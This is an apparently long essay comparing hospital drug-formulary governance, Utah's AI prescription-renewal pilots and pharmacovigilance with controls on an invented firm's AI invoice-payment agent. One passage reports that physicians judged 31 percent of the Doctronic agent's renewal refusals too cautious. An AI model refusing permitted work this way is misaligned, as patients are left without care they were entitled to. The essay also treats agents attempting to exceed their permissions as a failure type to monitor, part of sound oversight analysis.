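In January 2026, Singapore's government released its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework recommends that organizations limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, and that they decide when a person must approve an action, such as before an irreversible step.

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues propose risk tiers for medication agents that require more human review when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse, or when the treatment is harder to monitor. An agent could summarize a patient's drug history or spot a possible duplicate under lighter supervision, though a professional would still check its work. Both a pharmacist and a prescriber would have to approve an order to start a treatment or change a dose. When important information is missing, such as a patient's kidney function, the agent should ask for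 it instead of recommending a drug. Nobody has yet tested the scheme, but its criteria apply easily to other kinds of work. For example, a company could require more review for a payment to a newly opened foreign account because a mistaken payment there, unlike one to a regular supplier, probably can't be recovered.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any of these schemes by letting an AI agent renew prescriptions, under an agreement it made with the company Doctronic in January 2026. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) sets a 12-month term, so the permission has an expiry date from the start.

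The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances. It works from its own list of about 190 common drugs, which Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle calls a formulary. The company left out all injectable drugs as a precaution and hopes to add some later.

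Human review is meant to decrease in stages. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians check the agent's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. Accounts of the next stage differ. Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, says every decision for the next 1,000 patients is reviewed retrospectively, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10 percent of cases are checked. The third stage uses random sampling.

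The results from the first five months came out in May. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The physicians considered 31 percent of the agent's refusals too cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review.

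The two-physician figure is generous. A renewal passes if either physician accepts it, so a second opinion can only raise the agreement rate. A stricter test would also send some renewals the first physician approved to a second physician, to see whether the first had missed anything.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it began, called for its immediate suspension. The state replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but it will no longer apply once the pilot moves to the next stage. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits, and outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

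Utah set numerical conditions for a second pilot, run by a company called Legion. Physicians review the agent's decisions on the first 250 requests in advance and on the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires their rate of agreement with the agent to exceed 98 percent for the first group and 99 percent for the second. Monthly sampling follows. The agent must also pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

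Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short of the first threshold if Utah counted agreement the same way. The thresholds are also looser than they look, because an agent could pass the first with four disagreements in 250 requests even if its true rate of disagreement were more than 3 percent. Still, a firm would do well to copy the practice of writing the conditions down in advance. Under its entry, the invoice agent could gain permission to release small payments after 3,000 invoices without an error, and lose it if its errors exceed a stated number.

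In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually lead to care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. A month later the state published a draft law on clinical AI for its 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of system:

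- An assistive system drafts or suggests, and a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system can act first and leave the provider to check the action later, as long as it follows an approved protocol.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses and treatment decisions, including prescriptions, that no provider meaningfully reviews.

These classes fit the invoice agent quite well. The agent would be assistive if a clerk released every payment, and directive if it released small payments under written limits and a clerk checked them during the two-day delay. If nobody checked them, it would be autonomous, even with the same limits.

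### Setting the spending limit

Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 monthly invoices fall below the sponsor's proposed limit of $5,000 and 1,200 fall below $500. At an error rate of 1 percent, the two limits compare as follows.

| Limit per payment | Payments released unaided | Expected errors a month | Most money at risk a month | Payments left for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,800 | 18 | $90,000 | 200 |
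| $500 | 1,200 | 12 | $6,000 | 800 |

Losses would reach $90,000 only if every wrong payment were just under the limit, which can't be true if two-thirds of these invoices are below $500. If errors are equally common at every size, about 12 of the 18 would involve at most $500 each and the other 6 at most $5,000, for a total of up to $36,000. Lowering the limit would reduce possible losses by up to $30,000 a month.

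Lowering the limit from $5,000 to $500 would also give the clerk 600 more payments to check each month. At five minutes each, that is 50 hours, or $2,000 a month if the clerk's time costs $40 an hour. Without those checks, the firm would lose up to $7,500 a month on these payments, assuming it recovers three-quarters of the money it sends in error. The lower limit looks worthwhile even if the clerk catches only half of the errors.

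If a longer silent trial lowered the bound on the error rate to 0.1 percent, the expected loss on those 600 payments would be at most $750 a month, and paying a clerk $2,000 to prevent it would cost more than it saved. The committee could then raise the limit. A sponsor who wants more freedom for the agent therefore has a good reason to pay for more testing.

These are averages. With 18 errors expected, roughly one month in twenty would have more than 25, even if the errors were unrelated. Related errors are a bigger danger. If the agent misread the bank details of a supplier that sends 100 small invoices a month, it could make 100 wrong payments before anyone noticed. A separate limit for each supplier would stop these payments sooner than the limit on the monthly total.

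The firm should apply the limit to the amount the agent pays, not the amount on the invoice. Then, if the agent misreads a $480 bill as $4,800, the payment goes to a clerk. If it misreads a $48,000 bill as $480, the payment goes through, but the firm can send the rest.

### When human approval becomes a formality

A clerk's approval protects the firm only if the clerk would notice a wrong payment. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues point out that "human in the loop" can mean anything from a quick click to an independent assessment. They argue that review becomes a formality unless the reviewer has time, training, access to the relevant information, and the organization's support when overruling the system.

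*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) supports the concern. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20 percent correctly, and even the most experienced classified fewer than half correctly. A clerk would see wrong payments far less often than these radiologists saw wrong suggestions, and so would have less reason to stay alert.

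In the early reviews at the North Carolina hospitals, pharmacists worked from the medical record alone in 58 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent in the later reviews, and were much less likely to call the doctor. They had other duties and often lacked laboratory results. They also objected less often, as one would expect of reviewers with less information, though the pharmacists decided for themselves what counted as inappropriate.

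Utah's draft law tries to address this problem by defining meaningful review. The text quoted in Nonalgorithmic requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Under a similar rule for payments, a clerk who selects 200 payments and clicks "approve all" would clearly fail, but one who opens each payment for three seconds might formally comply.

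Restrictions can also shift responsibility to the wrong person. Jenkins and Tamma (2021), in *Thinking Beyond the "Core" Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, object that both preauthorization and later review make the stewardship team responsible for good prescribing, when the prescriber should be. Similarly, if a clerk approves every payment an agent proposes, the agent's sponsor may come to blame the clerk for each wrong payment and lose interest in fixing the agent. The firm should record what the agent proposed separately from what the clerk approved, and count the agent's errors against the sponsor even when the clerk catches them.

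An organization can often tell from the workload, in advance, whether people will properly check what they approve. Checking all 2,000 payments at five minutes each would take 167 hours a month, a full-time job, and might eliminate the savings. A sponsor who promises both full human approval and large savings is probably assuming that each check takes a few seconds. Asking the clerk to check only the 800 payments of $500 or more would cut the work to 67 hours.

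Those 800 include the 200 payments of $5,000 or more, which have no upper limit. At an error rate of 1 percent, the agent would get two of them wrong every month. If planted errors show that clerks catch only half, clerks would approve one wrong payment each month. For these payments, the clerk should type the amount and account number from the invoice before seeing the agent's version, and the software should hold the payment if the two don't match. Because the invoice may be forged, the clerk should also compare the account number with one the supplier has confirmed by telephone.

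## Enforcing the list and handling exceptions

The restrictions on the invoice agent achieve little if a clerk can open a different agent in a web browser. Hospitals have a stronger barrier because the pharmacy holds the drugs, but some doctors still find ways around it.

### How a formulary binds

According to Pharmacy Times' *Hospital Formulary Management*, most hospitals have a closed formulary, which usually offers only one or two drugs in each class. If a doctor orders a different drug, the hospital often won't have it in stock.

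The electronic record adds a second, earlier control by showing prescribers the restrictions as they order. During a shortage, the hospital can also use it to block orders for the drug or steer prescribers to an alternative. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend setting deadlines for building each committee decision into the record. Until a decision is built in, many prescribers won't know about it.

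A doctor can click past a warning but can't give a patient a drug that the pharmacy won't release. A firm that relies only on a written AI policy has no equivalent of the pharmacy's control, so employees can ignore the policy and use an unapproved agent.

### Nonformulary requests

Ciccarello and colleagues advise hospitals to decide nonformulary requests quickly. They say hospitals can approve a request if, for example, the patient is allergic to the listed drug, the listed drug has failed, or no listed drug treats the condition. They suggest extra guidance for unlisted drugs that are risky, expensive or complicated to prepare. Many orders for unlisted drugs never become requests, because the pharmacist can substitute a listed equivalent under rules the committee has already approved.

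The process should also give the committee data on trends in nonformulary use. A single request may reflect an unusual patient, but thirty requests for the same drug suggest that the list has a gap or that a group of doctors never accepted the committee's choice. The committee can tell which by looking at who made the requests and what reasons they gave.

The grounds for a formulary exception carry over to agents fairly well. A department could ask to use an unlisted agent because the listed one has failed at the task, no listed agent does the job, or the listed agent's vendor can't lawfully receive the data. Preference alone would not qualify. If six departments request the same translation agent within a quarter, the committee should review it for the list instead of continuing to handle requests individually.

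### Workarounds and delays

The antibiotic trials found that restrictions can improve prescribing, but they work only if doctors don't avoid them. *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues, 2007) examined whether doctors at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital waited until the approval desk closed to order restricted drugs. Doctors needed approval for these drugs between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. Between 10 and 11 p.m., 57.0 percent of antimicrobial orders were for restricted drugs, compared with 49.9 percent during the rest of the day.

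LaRosa and colleagues also checked how many of these treatments continued once the approval desk reopened. Among surgical patients, 60.0 percent of the restricted treatments ordered in the hour after 10 p.m. continued, compared with 98.1 percent of those ordered in the hour before. For other patients, the figures were 70.8 and 84.2 percent. The researchers concluded that doctors were waiting until after 10 p.m. to order restricted drugs, a practice known as stealth dosing.

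The difference in continuation is weaker evidence that doctors waited until 10 p.m. than it looks. Orders placed before then had already needed approval, so more of them would be continued after the next day's review even if no doctor had waited. The jump in restricted orders during the first hour after 10 p.m. is better evidence, though it is only seven percentage points.

Duke University Hospital had a different experience, which Yarrington, Wrenn and colleagues described in a conference poster, *Effect of Loosening Overnight Restrictions on Antimicrobial Starts*. Duke had required approval around the clock, then began to let doctors start two restricted drugs without it between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Over 61 weeks, doctors started these drugs 1,728 times. The overnight share of orders rose from about 13 to 17 percent, but the researchers found no sign that doctors were holding orders until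 the evening. They saw a small increase between 1 and 5 a.m., perhaps because some doctors had previously put off calls that would wake a specialist.

Total orders at Duke also began to rise after the change, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one unusual week. It is therefore unclear from the poster whether the looser rule increased use.

Doctors have good reason to resent approval rules, because they can slow urgent treatment. Winters, Thiemann and Brotman (2010), in *Impact of a restrictive antimicrobial policy on the process and timing*, examined 3,251 urgent first doses at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Restricted drugs needed approval by day, but the first dose was exempt at night, which allowed a comparison of the same drugs with and without the rule.

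| Urgent orders | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted drugs, more than 1 hour late | 46.1% | 38.8% |
| Unrestricted drugs, more than 1 hour late | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| Restricted drugs, more than 2 hours late | 24.0% | 16.4% |
| Unrestricted drugs, more than 2 hours late | 15.1% | 14.3% |

The approval rule seems to have made about one in fourteen restricted daytime orders take more than an hour. The true effect may be larger, because the study left out orders that took more than four hours. It had no data on whether the delays harmed anyone. More than a third of the unrestricted doses were also late, so the hospital had a wider problem with delays that approval made worse.

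Part of the delay may have come from how doctors requested approval. They had to telephone a specialist or fax a form, both outside the ordering software. A firm can avoid this by putting the exception request on the screen where the agent's work stops, and by recording how long each answer takes.

A hospital can also fail to enforce its rule without anyone trying to evade it. *Stealth Stewardship* (Kim, Greenfield and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 orders for restricted drugs from three months of 2022 at Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital, which uses preauthorization. It found no documented approval for 43 of them, or 24 percent.

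Twenty of those 43 orders were for patients the infectious disease service was already seeing. Its members can grant approval themselves, so many of these cases were probably paperwork failures. The 16 orders that had run past their approved duration are more worrying, because somebody had set an end date and the pharmacy kept dispensing. The researchers suspected that staff turnover, frequent handoffs and too little training were to blame.

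### A day's supply without approval

The Johns Hopkins researchers suggested exempting the first urgent dose from approval. In September 2019, Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis went further by letting doctors order up to 24 hours of certain restricted drugs without approval. The stewardship team received an immediate notice and reviewed each order within a day. Only an infectious disease prescriber could order more.

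*Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* (Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 149 orders from the first eight months. Of the 43 provisional orders that no specialist extended, 72 percent met the hospital's criteria for appropriate use, compared with all of the provisional orders that a specialist extended and 97 percent of the orders that a specialist started.

The rule worked less well when the 24 hours ran out. Of the 34 patients who moved from a provisional order to a specialist's, 8 (24 percent) received their next dose at least 90 minutes late, with a median delay of 252 minutes. Two of the eight had another documented reason for the delay, such as a lost intravenous line. The hospital had moved some of the delay from the first dose to a later one, which is probably safer but still undesirable.

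Smith and colleagues saw no sign of doctors gaming the rule, and nobody repeated a provisional order to get a second free day. But the study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether 72 percent was better or worse than the figure under strict approval.

Texas Children's adopted a narrower version in November 2023, after a sharp rise in overnight calls to specialists about meropenem, a powerful antibiotic. Doctors may now give one dose between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. without calling. *Overnight Meropenem Approval at Stand-Alone Children's Hospital* (Hellner, Stimes and Palazzi, 2026) reports 56 overnight courses in about the first ten months, six of which broke the one-dose limit. Ordering software that blocked a second dose would have prevented all six violations, but it might also have blocked a dose that a child needed.

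### How many people use AI without approval

An employee who wants an unlisted AI tool can start using it without waiting for approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents an open tool for finding unapproved agents on company computers, cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people. In that survey, 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used AI.

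Companies with an interest in the results paid for most of the newer surveys. These surveys include PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) and Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). PagerDuty sells software for IT operations, and Okta sells identity and access controls. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* uses a survey that the company commissioned, and it promotes the company's product for managing agents. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) covers a survey by Resume Now, a career platform. For hospitals, the main source is a survey that Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned.

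| Who paid | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers at large companies, April 2026 | 66% of those who had used AI for work had used tools they believed were not allowed |
| Okta | 492 knowledge workers, March 2026 | 52% had used AI tools without approval |
| Resume Now | 1,020 employees, May 2026 | 76% had used AI tools they found themselves |
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 hospital and other health workers, December 2025 | 17% had used unauthorized AI tools |
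| Microsoft | 1,725 data security leaders, summer 2025 | 29% of employees had used unapproved agents |

An employer may accept a tool that an employee finds, so Resume Now's 76 percent doesn't measure rule-breaking. Microsoft's figure is the only one about agents, but it comes from security leaders, who can't see everything their colleagues do. Everyone in Okta's sample of workers already used AI, which pushes its figure up. But even 17 percent of the invented firm's staff would be 850 people.

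In Okta's survey, 90 percent of executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organization used. Only 6 percent of employees who used unapproved tools said they did so because they did not know they needed approval. Far more said that their own accounts were easier to use (80 percent), that their team considered the practice normal (78 percent), or that approval was too slow or difficult (57 percent). For an accounts department, the most worrying result may be that 28 percent of those using unapproved tools had shared banking or payment information with AI.

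Punishment is common and doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In PagerDuty's survey, 48 percent of the rule-breakers had faced formal consequences such as a warning, but the survey doesn't show whether they stopped afterwards. Among all respondents, 81 percent thought that their company had different AI rules for its leaders or applied the rules to them differently, and rules that people think are unequal are hard to enforce. An Okta executive quoted by Human Resources Director said that outright bans lead people to hide their AI use more, which is plausible, although Okta has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative to bans.

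Health workers often break the rules because they have no approved tool. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, nearly half of respondents said they turned to AI partly to work faster, and a third said their workplace lacked the approved tools they wanted, according to IT Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings*. One in ten had used an unauthorized tool for direct patient care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, a study of physicians' written answers, likewise found that physicians used such tools mainly to make up for a lack of approved ones.

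Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, has responded by making approved tools easier to get. Girish Nadkarni, its chief AI officer, says in TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* that staff can open Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini with their normal hospital login. Mount Sinai does not penalize unapproved use. It has a code of conduct, takes questions by email and through a digital help desk, and has a site where staff can suggest tools.

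Nadkarni gives no figures on whether unapproved use has fallen. Jessica Lamb, a McKinsey partner who advises health companies, told IT Brew that the problem has shrunk as most organizations have adopted a general-purpose model and explained the rules for using it. Neither source is neutral, but the reasons employees give in the surveys support the approach.

Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that health systems need to evaluate AI faster while keeping the process open to the people it affects. This is a reason for the invented firm to answer simple requests within days. If a committee takes three months to approve a drafting tool, employees will learn not to ask for approval, and they may not ask about a payment agent either.

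### A pharmacy counter for agents

Employees will be much less tempted to use an unapproved chatbot if the approved one is good. For agents that act on the firm's own systems, the firm can also restrict access to approved agents, much as a hospital pharmacy controls which drugs it dispenses.

The standards for doing this are unfinished. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to demonstrate how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents, but it sets no requirements. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors.

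Booth and colleagues start from the idea that access systems should distinguish agents from people. Each agent would have its own identity, linked to the person it acts for, and the log would record each action under that identity. One standard under consideration, OAuth, issues tokens, digital passes that specify what their holder may do. Another, SCIM, can create, change and cancel an identity across many systems.

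A firm also needs a registry, which is its formulary in a form that software can check. Microsoft describes one that includes unapproved agents the firm has discovered, so that it can restrict or quarantine them. With these parts, a payment by the invoice agent could work as follows:

1. The agent identifies itself to the firm's access server with its own credentials.
2. The server finds the agent's entry in the registry. If the approval is current, the server issues a token that lets the agent prepare payments and release those under $500. The token expires after an hour.
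3. The agent sends the payment to an access gateway, a checkpoint between agents and the payment system. The gateway checks the token, the amount and the monthly total.
4. The gateway accepts or refuses the payment and logs the decision, along with the agent's version.

When the agent's six-month permission to release payments ends, the server stops issuing tokens that include it, and the last one expires within the hour. Nobody has to remember the end date, as someone had to at Virginia Commonwealth. The committee can also use the log of refusals as it would use data on nonformulary requests. For example, a hundred refused payments of $510 would be a reason to review the limit.

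The gateway has a serious gap, though. If a clerk logs in to the payment system and lets a browser agent take over, the system can't tell the agent from the clerk. Booth and colleagues ask for advice on how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. In the meantime, the firm could require a fingerprint on a separate device for each release above $500. The agent could still prepare these payments, but the clerk would have to be present to release them.

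Most organizations don't yet apply even basic controls everywhere. Only 34 percent of the executives in Okta's survey said their organization always applied the same security controls to agents and other automated workers as to humans.

### A 24-hour exception for the invoice agent

Suppose one of the invented firm's clerks is ill on the 29th of the month, and 120 payments between $500 and $5,000 are waiting for a person to release them. They are due on the 31st and the bank holds every payment for two days, so they have to go out on the 29th. Checking them at five minutes each would take ten hours. Like Barnes-Jewish, the firm could grant a temporary permission immediately, with a review the next day.

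| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | A clerk is ill and 120 payments are due on the 31st |
| What changes | The agent may release payments under $5,000 instead of under $500 |
| What stays the same | Invoices must match a purchase order, suppliers' bank details must not have changed in 90 days, and the bank waits two days |
| Cap | 120 payments and $240,000 in total |
| Who grants it | A finance manager named in advance by the committee, and never the sponsor |
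| Duration | 9 a.m. on the 29th to 9 a.m. on the 30th, with no renewal |
| Review | A clerk checks all 120 payments on the 30th |

If the agent gets 1 percent of payments wrong, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of the 120 is wrong. The review still protects the firm, because the clerk can cancel a payment until the bank sends it on the 31st. Checking a sample of 30 would save time but would miss any particular wrong payment three times out of four.

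The exception therefore gives the accounts department a day to borrow someone from another team, but it doesn't reduce the work. The firm should cancel any payment that nobody has checked by the evening of the 30th, since paying a supplier late usually costs less than paying the wrong recipient.

The late doses at Barnes-Jewish suggest that ending the permission needs as much planning as starting it. At 9 a.m. on the 30th, the agent should return to its $500 limit and pass any unreleased payments to a clerk's queue. The software should warn the clerk two hours earlier, so that 40 unpaid invoices don't go unnoticed until the afternoon.

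The committee should see every exception at its next meeting. If the accounts department asks for one at the end of three months out of four, either it is short of staff or the agent's limit is too low. The committee should then either change the agent's entry based on new test results or tell the department to hire someone.

### Signs that people are ignoring the list

If a department of 200 people has never asked for an agent or an exception, its employees are probably using unapproved tools, given how common that is. The firm can compare the department's requests with expense claims for AI subscriptions and with the AI services that company computers connect to. An anonymous survey would also help, since many employees won't admit to unapproved use under their own names.

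Timing and size can also reveal that people are evading the rules. Restricted antibiotic orders rose after 10 p.m. in Philadelphia, and a firm might similarly see agents' payments cluster just below a limit, or exception requests arrive when the most lenient manager is on duty. If a clerk's login releases a payment every four seconds all afternoon, the clerk is either approving payments without looking or letting an unapproved agent do the work.

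The Virginia Commonwealth audit is worth copying because it began with drugs that patients had received and then looked for the approvals. A firm should likewise pick 100 payments at random from the bank's records and trace each one to the person or agent that released it and the permission that allowed it. If the firm starts from its registry, it will find only the agents it already knows about. By the rule of three, even if all 100 payments check out, up to 3 percent of the firm's payments could still lack a valid permission.

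## Monitoring an agent after it is admitted

An agent can have valid permission to make a payment and still send it to the wrong supplier. The invented firm uses tests before admission to estimate how often that will happen, but the estimate may be too low, and the agent's work may change. Hospitals have the same problem with drugs, because some harms appear only once many people are taking a drug.

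### Why hospitals keep watching approved drugs

Drug trials are too small to reveal rare harms. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) says that studies generally don't exceed 3,000 participants and often leave out patients who have several illnesses or take other drugs. MDedge reports that most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

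Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people took it in trials, there would be a 74 percent chance that none of them had liver failure. If a million people took it after approval, about 100 would.

Safety problems often emerge after a drug is approved. Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, 32 percent of them had at least one safety event, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). The researchers counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so a hospital that learns of a problem can usually keep the drug but has to change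 how it uses it.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs approved that way between 2011 and 2020. It found that 69 percent had later safety actions, the first after a median of 2.2 years. This rate doesn't show that the cancer drugs are twice as dangerous as the drugs Ross's team studied, because it includes ordinary new label warnings, which Ross's team left out. Only 12 percent of the cancer drugs received a new boxed warning.

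Rare faults in an agent can show up sooner than rare side effects of a drug. The invoice agent handles 24,000 invoices a year, so a fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 would occur about twice a year, though someone would still have to notice it.

### The hospital's tools

According to Ciccarello and colleagues, the medication-use evaluation, due 6 to 12 months after a drug is admitted, matters most for drugs that clinicians might use inappropriately. Expensive, heavily used or troublesome drugs are also good candidates. A hospital can repeat the evaluation after changing a policy to see whether the change helped.

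Such an evaluation can show that a good drug is going to the wrong patients. The equivalent for the invoice agent would evaluate the accounts department as much as the software. The firm would check whether only trained staff run the agent, and whether clerks really type in the details of large payments before they see the agent's version. The agent's permission to release payments ends after six months, so the firm should carry out the evaluation in the fifth month and give the committee the results before it decides on renewal.

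Hospitals also collect reports of adverse events and near misses, such as a wrong dose that a nurse notices in time. Ciccarello and colleagues want the pharmacy committee to review these reports consistently, along with events at other organizations. Patients, caregivers, clinicians and manufacturers can all report a suspected reaction to the FDA. The FDA may then change the drug's label or, in some cases, remove the drug from the market.

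Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to an official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, used studies that had looked intensively for reactions to estimate how many had gone unreported. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the review covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent.

Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 percent of the cases reached the national reporting program. At one Australian center, about 72 percent of severe skin reactions were reported. Differences among staff may explain part of this gap. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting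 of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that an earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

If accounts staff reported only 6 percent of errors, 20 wrong payments in a month would produce about one report, and 60 would produce three or four. The firm could easily mistake that difference for chance. The firm can learn of a new kind of fault from reports, but it needs another method to estimate how common the fault is.

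A report also doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. Doctors can stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, and they look for other drugs that might explain it. They sometimes restart the drug to see whether the reaction returns, which can provide strong evidence but is too dangerous after a severe reaction. Reviewers then classify the link as certain, probable, possible or unlikely. They have two other categories, one for reports they can't judge yet and one for reports they can never judge.

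### Algorithmovigilance

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of drugs in use. In 2021, the physician and informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for the same work applied to algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues develop the comparison in five areas: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard terms, causality and shared learning. They argue for these practices without testing them, but most would suit AI agents.

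Current monitoring of AI consists mostly of automated statistical tests for changes in a system's data or error rates. Balendran and colleagues find this too narrow, partly because it leaves out the people who work with the system. They want organizations to retest AI on data from later dates, other institutions and other settings, to ask users about it, and to issue periodic updates as drug manufacturers must.

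The invented firm, for example, could retest its agent when the firm opens a foreign office, because a problem there would be slow to show up in the overall figures. If 100 of the 2,000 monthly invoices came from abroad, their error rate could rise from 1 to 10 percent while the overall rate rose only to about 1.5 percent.

Balendran and colleagues want anyone who comes into contact with an AI system, including patients, to be able to file a case report about an error. The report should give the system's version, the other software involved, the sequence of events and the working conditions, because automatic logs often lack this context.

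An agent's log can be far more complete than a patient's chart, because software can record every document the agent opens and every action it takes. But the log doesn't mark which actions were mistakes. A patient with a rash knows something is wrong, whereas a payment of $418 on a bill for $481 looks like any other payment. A supplier who is paid too little will probably complain, but one who is paid too much may keep quiet, so the firm should request regular statements from suppliers instead of waiting to hear from them.

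Standard terms make reports comparable. Drug regulators and companies share a dictionary, MedDRA, but two hospitals may describe the same AI failure differently. A firm can agree on its own list of failure types, which would expose a gap in the definition of an error for the invoice agent. If the agent pays the same bill twice, the second payment might not count as an error, because it goes to the right payee for the amount on the invoice. The list should include duplicate payments, late payments and attempts to exceed the agent's permissions.

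Agents have their greatest advantage over drugs in the search for a cause. Balendran and colleagues recommend reproducing an error under its original conditions and then running an ablation study, which tests how much each part of the system contributed. The firm can rerun an invoice with real payments blocked, then try a cleaner scan, then the previous version of the instructions. Rerunning the invoice shows whether the problem returns, as restarting a drug does, but it puts nobody at risk.

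The firm can run a fair replay only if it saved the model version, the instructions and the supplier records from the day of the error. It also has to repeat the replay, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent misread an invoice in 5 percent of runs, 14 replays would have about an even chance of showing no error. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 60 error-free replays to conclude that the rate was below 5 percent. An agent that negotiates with people is harder to replay, because their answers depend on what it writes.

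Balendran and colleagues warn against switching a system off without first trying to correct it, because a shutdown can disrupt work that depends on the system.

Drug information sheets sort side effects by frequency, and Balendran and colleagues want AI systems to come with similar tables. A side effect is "common" if it affects at least 1 patient in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10, and "rare" if it affects at least 1 in 10,000 but fewer than 1 in 1,000. At an error rate of 1 percent, the invoice agent's registry entry would list wrong payments as a common side effect, a label that a clerk may find easier to remember than a percentage.

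Organizations that share results can also spot problems too rare for any one of them to notice alone. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, describes a registry run by the American College of Radiology. The registry pools results from certain AI tools at participating organizations and reports back to each of them. Firms that use the same invoice agent could pool their results too, though they might be reluctant to disclose their mistakes.

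### What hospitals do in practice

Little evidence exists on how well any of this works for AI. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, screened 628 records and found 18 relevant studies. Only a few examined the monitoring of tools in live use, mostly in radiology and in wealthy countries. Almost no trials compare ways of monitoring. The review also excluded purely administrative AI, so it offers no direct evidence on tools like the invoice agent.

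Some of the 18 studies show that overall performance can mislead. One found clinically important changes in the data without an obvious fall in performance. In another, a model that was working well could seem to get worse because clinicians acted on its predictions and changed the outcomes, and retraining it on those outcomes could have done harm. A third, by Hwang and colleagues, found that hospitals differ substantially in how they evaluate AI and monitor it after introduction.

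*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of monitoring. It describes a team in the Mayo Clinic's radiology department that has introduced 17 of its own algorithms since 2019 and began monitoring in earnest in the spring of 2024. Automatic alerts report technical failures every day. Each week the team reviews how often each algorithm ran and whether the images have changed, and each year it reviews every algorithm in depth and asks users for their views.

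The weekly counts, the simplest of these checks, showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. A change in the technical systems had cut off the other algorithm, which the team retired because a similar model was already available.

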